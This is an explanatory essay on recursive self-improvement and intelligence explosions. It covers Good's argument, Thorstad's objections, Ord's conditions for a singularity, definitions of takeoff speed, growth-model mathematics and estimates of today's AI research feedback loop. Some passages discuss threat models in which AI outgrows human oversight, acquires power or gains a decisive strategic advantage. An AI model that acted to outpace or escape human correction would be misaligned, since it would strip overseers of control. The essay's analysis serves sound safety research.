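# Self-improving AI, the speed of its growth, and human control

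## Two questions about growth, strength and control

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing part or all of the work of building better AI, which then does that work better. A modest form already exists. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists cases in which people used AI to find better methods for training neural networks, design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, and help write the code of new AI systems. He uses the term broadly, to include cases where people still do nearly all the work, and whether the gains die out or keep accelerating.

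Self-improvement raises a question about speed, namely whether an AI could outgrow the people who are supposed to control it. A second question, about strength, is whether an AI that grows only slowly could still overpower a group of people. This second question has less to do with self-improvement than one might expect.

### Good's argument

Most of the debate goes back to a few lines by the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In steps, the argument runs:

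1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

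Ord points out that Good's argument needs step 4, which Good leaves unstated. Good also concluded that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His argument gives no reason to believe that the machine will meet this crucial condition. He suggested that the machine might be worth a million times what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, but he was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

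Good had been working on the idea for some years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) described machines designing better machines, leading to either utopia or human extermination, and advised giving the machines the aim of serving people. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for slightly more money, one with that of a baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978. In that essay, "explosive" described scientific progress far faster than any before. "Intelligence explosion" now usually means a period in which recursive self-improvement compresses years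 of AI progress into months or less.

The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4. A machine that designs better than any person can presumably beat the design that people gave it, but the next improvement may not come as easily or as soon. Good guessed that if someone could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, double the money would "fairly probably" buy ultraintelligence. The explosion depends on something like this relationship between effort and intelligence holding repeatedly.

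The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks research usually gets harder as it advances. He compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded over forty drugs that US regulators approved, but in the 2000s it yielded less than one. Hardware capacity kept doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

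The chip case is evidence for both sides, though. The doublings continued because the industry added enough labour and capital to make up for the decline, and a self-improving AI would supply extra research labour. Whether the process speeds up or slows down therefore depends on which grows faster, the skill of the designers or the difficulty of the design. If each new machine is twice as good a designer as its maker, but the next improvement takes three times as much work, each generation takes 1.5 times as long as the last. The process then slows down even though the machines keep getting better. If each machine is instead three times as good and the next improvement takes twice as much work, each generation takes only two thirds as long as the last.

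The difficulty of improving a system might also rise without limit at some level of capability, creating a ceiling that no amount of effort could get it past. In 1962 Good thought it "odds on" that machines have no ceiling, but in a note to the same essay he allowed that a brain with too many neurons might have organisational problems it could not overcome, much as a firm or a country can grow too large. Ord expects real growth to stop fitting the explosive equations at some stage, perhaps because it nears an upper bound. He adds that this bound could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point, in which case growth would still have been explosive over an enormous range.

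There is another gap after step 5. The conclusion is about intelligence, which has no physical effect by itself. In a note at the end of Good's 1962 essay, the editor makes the related point that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress. The editor's example was psychical research, but a slow drug trial would also illustrate the point. Taking control away from people is also a practical problem. A system would need access, money, allies or machinery, and Good's argument has no step explaining how it would get them.

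### Level, growth rate, power and control

People in this debate often fail to distinguish four things: how capable an AI is, how fast its capability grows, how much power it has over events, and how well people can correct it. The same distinctions apply to a bookkeeper in a small firm.

A bookkeeper's level is how well she keeps the books today. A trainee may have a much lower level but a much higher growth rate, because every week he is still learning things she learned years ago. The owner can't tell from his growth rate whether he can do the tax return yet.

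Growth rates are also ambiguous. Thorstad distinguishes relative growth, where going from 1 to 2 is equivalent to going from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, where it is equivalent to going from 2 to 3. A quantity that doubles every two years has a constant relative growth rate and a rising absolute one, so two people can look at the same curve and disagree about whether it "accelerates". The size of the rate also matters a great deal. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, but only twenty years if the quantity doubles every two years.

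Power is what someone can make happen. If the trainee has the password to the firm's bank account and the experienced bookkeeper does not, he has more power over the firm's money, however skilled she is. Skill does help people acquire power (she may persuade the owner to give her the password), so capability is still relevant to the question about strength. But how much power skill brings varies a lot with the circumstances, and a system that many people rely on may have a good deal of power from the start, without having had to acquire it through skill.

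Human control of an AI means that people can notice what the system does, decide that it should do otherwise, and enforce that decision. Any of these can fail on its own, as they can for a business owner who relies on a bookkeeper. An owner who never opens the bank statements won't notice what the bookkeeper does, and one who opens them but can't follow them has no basis for a decision. Even an owner who sees the problem clearly may be unable to fix it if the bookkeeper is the only person who knows where anything is.

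Fast growth in capability makes an AI harder to control even when its power stays the same, because people need time to notice changes and decide how to respond. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the development of capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside AI companies, and society's ability to understand and respond. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar claim about institutions, which would have to make big decisions far faster than they are suited to. Control can also fail without any growth in capability, just as a bookkeeper can make herself indispensable over fifteen years without getting better at her job.

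### Two yardsticks for capability

Claims about level and growth rate need a unit, and current discussions mostly use two measures. One is the time horizon reported by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task, mostly software work, that takes a skilled person an hour. The horizon does not measure how long the model can run.

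The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single number. Its zero point is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale, so two models can be compared by the difference between their scores but not by the ratio.

Neither yardstick measures intelligence itself. A model whose time horizon doubles has not necessarily become twice as clever, and the increase may not carry over to tasks unlike those in the test. Thorstad raises this worry about the much bolder claim that machine intelligence grew by a factor of thirty-three million in fifty years. He asks which notion of intelligence could make that claim true and still support conclusions about machines surpassing people. The two yardsticks also don't measure power or control.

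### What counts as a slow takeoff

A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Writers disagree about how fast a takeoff will be, partly because they measure speed differently.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter on the subject, lists his milestones along the way: the crossover, after which most of the inputs to further growth come from the AI itself; then a single AI as capable as all of human civilisation; then "strong superintelligence". Even people who classify takeoffs by duration define the labels differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks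 or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. Bostrom would call both a six-month takeoff and a three-year one moderate, while they would call the first fast and the second slow.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test in 2018, based on world output. He defined takeoff as slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Daniel Kokotajlo quotes this definition in an analysis for the research project AI Impacts. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, because otherwise any one-year doubling would fall within a four-year one and every takeoff would count as slow. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, which is roughly six times the pace of recent decades and faster than the world economy has grown in the lifetime of anyone now living.

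Kokotajlo examined whether growth faster than that would be unprecedented. Using estimates of world output that reach back far beyond 10,000 BC, he checked whether each doubling in *n* years had followed an earlier doubling in at most 4*n* years. He found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled in as few as 4,000 years before that, and it probably made a similar jump between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Output estimates for the Stone Age are very rough, so these exceptions are weak evidence. The Industrial Revolution is not among them, so it counts as slow under Christiano's test.

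The Industrial Revolution also serves as a looser comparison. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports hearing Christiano say that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution lasted about a century, similar change would then take between one and ten years. Kokotajlo accepts the claim for the sake of argument and applies it to competition between AI projects. Thirty years of industrial-era progress would take 3 years at 10 times the speed and 0.3 years, about four months, at 100 times. A project with that much of a lead might hold what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for complete world domination. People who speak of a "soft" takeoff do not always consider how short the period is.

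Because the calendar and world output are separate measures, they can give opposite verdicts on one and the same scenario:

| Time from human level to far beyond it | World output | Bostrom's label | Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days | Weaker AI has already doubled it over four years | Fast | Slow |
| Three years | Doubles over four years, then within one | Moderate | Slow |
| Twenty years | Grows at ordinary rates, then doubles within one year | Slow | Not slow |

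The bottom row doesn't require a sudden jump in technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't, and points out that the AI part can grow quickly for a long time before anyone notices it in the total. Suppose AI accounts for one part in 5,000 of world output and grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows 3 percent a year. After five years, total output has risen by less than 80 percent, so it can't have doubled over any four-year interval. In the sixth year, it more than doubles. No four-year doubling has ended before the first one-year doubling begins, so takeoff is not slow by Christiano's test, even though AI's growth rate never changed.

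The word "slow" is also misleading because if weaker AI transforms the economy before human-level AI arrives, people feel the effects sooner, and AI research itself may speed up. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* suggests "long duration" and "short duration" as replacements, and prefers to measure the time between levels of capability, for example from AI that can triple research labour to AI that makes top human scientists obsolete. That approach seems better for questions about human control. An engineer investigating a fault, or a legislature drafting a law, needs a certain number of weeks, and a faster-growing economy does not reduce that number unless AI speeds up their work as well.

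## When self-improvement speeds up and when it dies away

Bostrom expressed the contest between the skill of the designers and the difficulty of the design as a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the key issue is "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to build better minds.

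The ratio is close to a definition, so the speed of growth depends on how design effort and recalcitrance change as the AI improves. Suppose the AI does all the design work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the two cancel out and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

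Bostrom illustrated an intelligence explosion with an example in which recalcitrance falls. Human effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. If the system's own effort starts out equal to the human effort and grows with its intelligence, the first doubling takes only 7.5 months. Thorstad notes that intelligence in this model has grown a thousandfold by shortly before month 18 and goes to infinity at month 18.

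### One equation, several kinds of growth

Economists usually write the feedback in a more general form, which Ord takes as his starting point. If A is some measure of AI capability, then

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here k sets the pace of growth, and the exponent r sets how that pace changes as A grows. The exponent is an elasticity, meaning that if A rises by 1 percent, the yearly gain in A rises by about r percent.

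When r is 0, growth is linear. When r is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential, and when r is 1, it is exponential. When r is above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, so A passes every finite value before a certain date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord uses the word only in that sense, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity.

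The boundary at r = 1 looks dramatic, but it can make surprisingly little difference over a finite range. Suppose k is 1 per year and A starts at 1:

| Exponent r | First doubling | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.0 months | 5.0 years | 7.5 years | Infinite at year 10 |
| 1.0 | 8.3 months | 6.9 years | 13.8 years | Doubling time stays the same |
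| 0.9 | 8.6 months | 10.0 years | 29.8 years | Each doubling takes longer |

Growth in the bottom row takes only twice as long as growth in the top row to reach a thousandfold gain, even though the top row is usually called explosive and the bottom row is said to fizzle out. Their first doubling times differ by about half a month, which is probably too little to detect with today's rough measures of AI capability. The gap becomes enormous only if growth continues through many more orders of magnitude, which depends on how high the ceiling is.

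The pace k can matter more than the exponent. Doubling k from 1 to 2 per year halves all the times in the table. A fizzling process with r = 0.9 then makes a thousandfold gain in 5.0 years, the same as the explosive process with k = 1. Whether growth will explode is therefore a separate question from whether it will be fast, and people often answer one when asked the other.

### Where the exponent comes from

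An exponent for AI research doesn't have to be a pure guess. Several recent models derive it from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Ord's notation, its central equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In Jones's theory, A is the stock of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work and needing coordination. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers working at once make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The parameter β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, as in Thorstad's fishing pond. The exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so with a fixed number of researchers the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Jones explained that growth was steady because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, was growing.

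AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. Let A now be the computational efficiency of AI, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power yields. The total amount of AI labour is then compute multiplied by efficiency, or L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays constant, δ × C^λ is the k of the earlier equation, and the exponent is r = 1 + λ − β. The percentage growth rate rises when λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra labour from each gain more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

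Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by about 1.52. But new ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by about 0.71. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by about 7 percent, so each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last. If efficiency gains didn't produce any more researchers, each doubling would take about 41 percent longer than the last.

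Some papers use r for the ratio λ/β instead of the exponent, so values of r from different papers may not be comparable. The ratio is the number of times output doubles when research input doubles, and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports returns in this form. The exponent and the ratio are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but their values differ. In the example above, the exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.2, the exponent is 1.4 and the ratio is 3. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.1, the ratio is still 3 but the exponent is only 1.2, so the ratio alone doesn't determine the exponent.

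The ratio is also a kind of reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates such a number by multiplying the amount by which a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity by the fraction that survives the development process, then dividing by the rate at which research gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the result is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. For Jones's model, Burtsev's number is λ/β times the surviving fraction. If λ/β is 1.2 and every gain reaches the next system, the effects grow, but if failed evaluations and slow human review block a quarter of the gains, the number drops to 0.9 and the effects die away.

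Looking at one lab at a time can also mislead, because labs that could not sustain amplification alone may be able to sustain it together. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements, through published research, shared tools or people changing jobs. Under Burtsev's formula, the pair has a joint number of 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1 needed to sustain amplification.

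All of this concerns efficiency, not intelligence. Ord points out that the model describes a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers grow in number but need not get any cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. That seems right for labour, but the simple substitution leaves out the possibility that the extra researchers have too little computing power to test their ideas.

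### Faster than exponential, but no singularity

With the equation dA/dt = k × A^r, anything faster than exponential growth leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this follows from the choice of equation. If dA/dt = f(A), then the time needed to gain a small amount dA is dA/f(A). There is a singularity if and only if the sum of these times from the starting level to infinity is finite, and that sum is the time until the singularity.

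For f(A) = A × log(A), the sum is infinite even though growth is faster than exponential. If B = log(A), then dB/dt = B, so B grows exponentially and A grows as an exponential of an exponential. Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord suggests that something like this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their total number, because they learn a little from each other.

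In this continuous setting, such functions occupy a very narrow zone between exponential growth and singularity, and Ord thinks the possibility would hardly matter if progress were continuous. But progress comes in steps, because a better AI can't contribute to research until a lab has built it, tested it and put it to work. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time.

A singularity is impossible if the generation time never falls below some minimum, however large the improvements. Only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount of capability. Suppose a lab squares its AI's capability every month, from 2 to 4, then to 16 and 256. After a year, the capability has more than 1,200 digits, but it's still finite, and so is every later value. The doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at one month, so a shrinking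 doubling time is not a sign of a singularity.

Ord's theorem states exactly what a singularity requires when progress comes in steps. There is one if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many passes fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- The gains from all the passes add up to more than any finite amount. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

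The proof has three cases. If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many passes have happened by any given date, so A is still finite. If boundlessness fails, A stays under some limit even after infinitely many passes. If both conditions hold, infinitely many passes happen by a certain date, and A grows past every finite level by then.

Easily meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* of a year, the total time grows without limit, although very slowly, so there is no singularity even if each pass multiplies A by 2^A. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and a gain of only 1/*n* per pass is enough for a singularity. So a singularity depends much more on how quickly the loop shortens than on how much each pass achieves. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily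 close to zero. This makes faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity much more likely than the continuous equations suggest.

### Solomonoff's example with a floor

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) described a self-improvement loop that gets shorter as it repeats. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when only human computer scientists work on it, and that the speed of improvement is proportional to the size of the research community. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost halves in two years. As the community grows further, the process accelerates towards infinity. In his equations, it reaches infinity in under five years to more than 21, depending on how much people spend on machines. Cutting that spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times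 as long.

Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally. He noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he instead forecast growth of at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. His equations also depended on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially, which had so far required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits.

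Ord simplifies the idea to a series of doublings in computing speed. The first takes 2 years. The digital researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The times add up to 4 years, at which point computing speed is infinite.

Now suppose no generation can take less than one month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so the limit doesn't affect them, and after 46.5 months the machines are 32 times as fast as at the start. The sixth doubling would have taken three quarters of a month but now takes a full month, as does every doubling after it. After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, the machines are 64 times as fast as at the start.

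| | No floor | One-month floor | Six-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Just under 4 years | 4 years, 3.5 months | 7 years |
| Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | Just under 4 years | 5 years, 1.5 months | 12 years |

A one-month floor on the length of a generation removes the singularity but delays the thousandfold gain by less than four months. From then on, growth is exponential, at a factor of 4,096 per year. A six-month floor makes much more difference, because growth settles to a factor of four per year. Proving that a singularity is impossible is therefore not very reassuring by itself, because the speed of growth also depends on how long the shortest practical generation is.

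Ord thinks an explosion might go through four phases, and the example with a floor goes through roughly the middle two. At first, human researchers alone drive exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the research, generation times fall towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs, making growth faster than exponential. Once the loop can't get much shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens. This sequence assumes that each pass improves the AI by a constant percentage. If each pass added only a constant amount, growth with a floor would become linear.

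In Burtsev's model, more compute or more researchers can speed up a loop that is already amplifying, but the length of the cycle limits by how much. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effects of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of about 2.25 per year. Amplification can also be temporary in his model, since research can become hard enough to push the reproduction number back below 1 until someone finds a new approach.

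### Software, chip design and chip production

How long a generation takes depends on what the AI is improving. Davidson and colleagues, of the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three loops. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, data and ways of using existing models. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design that make each chip better. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, including mining the materials and constructing the factories.

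Software has the shortest delays. Training a new leading model takes about three months, by their estimate, and techniques that improve a model after its main training can take much less. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but making as many of the new chips as there are old ones might take about a year. A new manufacturing technique also has to be installed in the factories first. The chip production loop has to wait for new factories, which take years to build. Ord gives a wider range, from decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips to seconds for redesigning the software tools around a model. He expects very short loops like the last one to run out of improvements quickly, because they change only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research.

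The chip loops will probably also start later. An AI lab has direct access to its own researchers' work and can generate the data needed to automate it. But much of the knowledge in chip design belongs to specialists at other companies, who pass it on from master to apprentice, and testing an idea often takes a physical experiment. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

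Davidson and colleagues think the slower feedback loops are more likely to sustain acceleration. They give the software loop about even odds of doing so alone, but put chip technology at about 65 percent and chip production at about 80 percent, before allowing for human obstacles such as regulation. For chip production, they argue that if robots can build everything that chip-making requires, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much. That is a return of one, and any improvement in the robots themselves pushes it higher. Scarce raw materials could lower the returns, although Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity.

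So if the software loop dies away, the other two could still produce an explosion, but it would probably begin at a pace that people have seen before. The software loop could surprise people most, though its returns are the least certain. Even for that loop, Davidson and colleagues consider a takeoff in minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because compute is limited and training takes months.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies to them

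Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI can sustain the growth needed for an intelligence explosion, in which its general intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond the human level. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to human intelligence. But he regards sustained acceleration as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and notes that fast growth often slows. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion.

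The population forecast is a good warning against extending a curve indefinitely. It is a weaker argument against explosive growth over a limited range, because population did grow very fast before it slowed down, and such growth can matter even if it never reaches infinity.

A more specific objection is that research gets harder. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making widgets. It pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3 percent more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year. At that rate the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself, so the savings can't fund a growing research programme. Every company has a similar loop, in which research raises profits and profits pay for research, but no company's growth has accelerated until it dominated the world.

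A self-improvement loop can accelerate even as research gets harder, provided each doubling of research effort still yields more than one doubling of output. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity doubled about 21 times while research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Making up for that fall took a little over four doublings of research effort, so each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings of capacity. If the added capacity had supplied the extra effort, the loop would have accelerated. Davidson and colleagues also arrive at about five for computing power per dollar. They caution that this figure counts all research inputs, while AI would supply only the thinking, and that returns should fall as chips approach physical limits. They still expect more than one doubling per doubling of effort.

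Bostrom treated the historical doubling of capacity as the result of roughly constant effort. Thorstad correctly objects that the effort was not constant, and he concludes that recalcitrance was rising. The effort per doubling did rise, but Thorstad defines recalcitrance as the effort per unit of capability, and by the same numbers the research effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If effort grows in proportion to capability, correcting Bostrom's mistake lowers the exponent for chips from 2 to about 1.8, still well above 1.

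Thorstad's better objection to Bostrom's example is that transistors aren't intelligence. He cites a survey which found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. If intelligence behaves the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

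However, whether an improvement counts as linear depends on the scale. Researchers often rate chess and Go programs by Elo score, which Ord points out is basically the logarithm of a player's strength. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so if a program's score rises linearly, its odds of winning rise exponentially. It isn't clear that either scale is the right one. This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it doesn't support the claim that intelligence grows exponentially, which also depends on the scale.

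Ord's test for a singularity gives the same result for a measure and its logarithm, because if one grows without limit, so does the other. Some other changes of measure affect the result. For example, an AI's average time between failures can go to infinity when its success rate on a fixed set of tasks merely reaches 100 percent, and Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. He also doubts that unlimited computing power would make current AI good at everything, particularly where no automatic check can tell a good output from a bad one. An efficiency explosion could therefore leave an AI weak at some kinds of research, which gives some support to Thorstad's distinction between computing power and intelligence.

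Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If nine tenths of a procedure becomes almost instantaneous but the last tenth can't speed up, the whole procedure gets at most ten times faster. In AI research, the bottleneck might be computing power for experiments. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that even a huge number of virtual researchers couldn't test all their ideas. New hardware needs mines, factories and energy, and Thorstad doesn't find it plausible that all of these would suddenly become thousands of times more efficient.

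Davidson and colleagues expect labs to automate the fastest parts of the process first, then use the resulting AI to help shorten the slower ones. They also think some of the slowest parts, such as basic materials science, contribute only a little to progress. This is plausible, but it depends on what AI turns out to be good at, and it doesn't show that every important delay can shrink. Bottlenecks are probably the strongest objection to very large speed-ups, though not to a tenfold one.

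Measurements of today's returns can't fully settle the dispute. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and cited the gap between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person as evidence. Thorstad objects that this is one data point from the beginning of computing, when the easiest ideas had yet to be found. Ord's mathematics implies that whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole curve, so evidence from a limited stretch can neither confirm a singularity nor rule it out. For example, growth that starts at 10 percent a month and rises by ten percentage points every month never reaches a singularity, though its first few months might look like the run-up to one. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests requiring leading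 labs to report their generation times as well.

### Losing control without a singularity

A singularity may well be impossible, but people could lose control of AI without one. Ord gives the example of AI that makes all AI research ten times faster. The growth curve keeps the same shape, but each year brings a decade of ordinary progress. Davidson and colleagues would count a large enough speed-up of this kind as an intelligence explosion, even if progress never accelerated again. Ord's example is also compatible with Thorstad's bottleneck, which still allows a tenfold gain in Thorstad's own example.

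Suppose capability doubles every year when people do the research. With a tenfold speed-up, it would double about every five weeks and grow about a thousandfold in a year, even though r is exactly 1 and no doubling is shorter than the last. By the end of a six-month safety review, the latest system would be ahead of the one reviewed by five years of progress at the old pace, instead of six months.

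## How strong the self-improvement loop is today

AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and presumably speeds up their research. That speed-up can feed on itself only if each gain in capability adds at least as much research as the next gain costs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put rough numbers on both sides of this comparison. They ask whether there is self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips, and conclude that there probably isn't yet. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for what Ord calls a singularity.)

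### What an index point costs and what it brings in

In their model, research raises algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles, a lab can train an equally capable model with half the computing power, or a better model with the same amount. Better models then add to research effort, a single quantity that combines human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments. The loop sustains itself if

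return to research × effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research effort > 1

The return to research is the ratio λ/β from the previous section, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by comparing the growth rates of efficiency and research effort. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that efficiency had roughly tripled every year. Staff numbers at leading labs have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has tripled every year too. Because the two growth rates are about equal, they estimate a return of about 1.

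The estimate of how efficiency affects capability uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. Comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power gives an elasticity of about 6.5, meaning that 1 percent more efficiency adds about 0.065 index points. One extra point therefore takes about 15 percent more efficiency, which takes about 15 percent more research effort. So the loop sustains itself only if a model that is one point better raises research effort by at least 15 percent. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so their developer, Anthropic, would have met this condition if switching from the first to the second had made its research 15 percent more productive.

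There is hardly any direct evidence on whether it did, so Cunningham and colleagues work out an average over a longer period. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In a survey published with another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. To average 15 percent, the gain would have had to be about tenfold.

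With these numbers, the three terms multiply to about 0.56. A 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of 0.56 percent, then 0.32 percent, and so on until the effect dies away. In this picture, AI speeds up progress, but progress still depends on labs hiring more people and buying more chips.

### Which numbers are guesses

The 6.5 is the best measured of the three terms. The fourfold gain is a self-report, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high, and the growth of research effort is partly an assumption, because labs don't publish how they divide their research spending. Small changes to these inputs can reverse the answer:

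| Change to the inputs | Needed per point | Estimated per point | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | No |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% | Yes |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% | No |
| Research effort doubles every year instead of tripling | 10% | 9% | Just short |
| Efficiency has half the assumed effect on capability | 31% | 9% | No |
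| Claude makes engineers twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% | No |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 19% | Yes |

The tenfold figure for efficiency is a published estimate that covers all the software that goes into a model, whereas the threefold figure covers only pretraining, the long first phase of training. But another estimate for all the software is 3.5-fold, which would lower the threshold only to about 13 percent. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold in the years when efficiency was growing tenfold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

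The effect of efficiency on capability could be well below 6.5 if labs stopped adding computing power. That estimate assumes that better algorithms and more computing power are interchangeable. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms have improved faster for very large models than for small ones, so some of the gains may have depended on models getting bigger. Cunningham and colleagues add that labs may have developed algorithms suited to large models because they expected to keep scaling up. A lab with a fixed number of chips might look for different algorithms.

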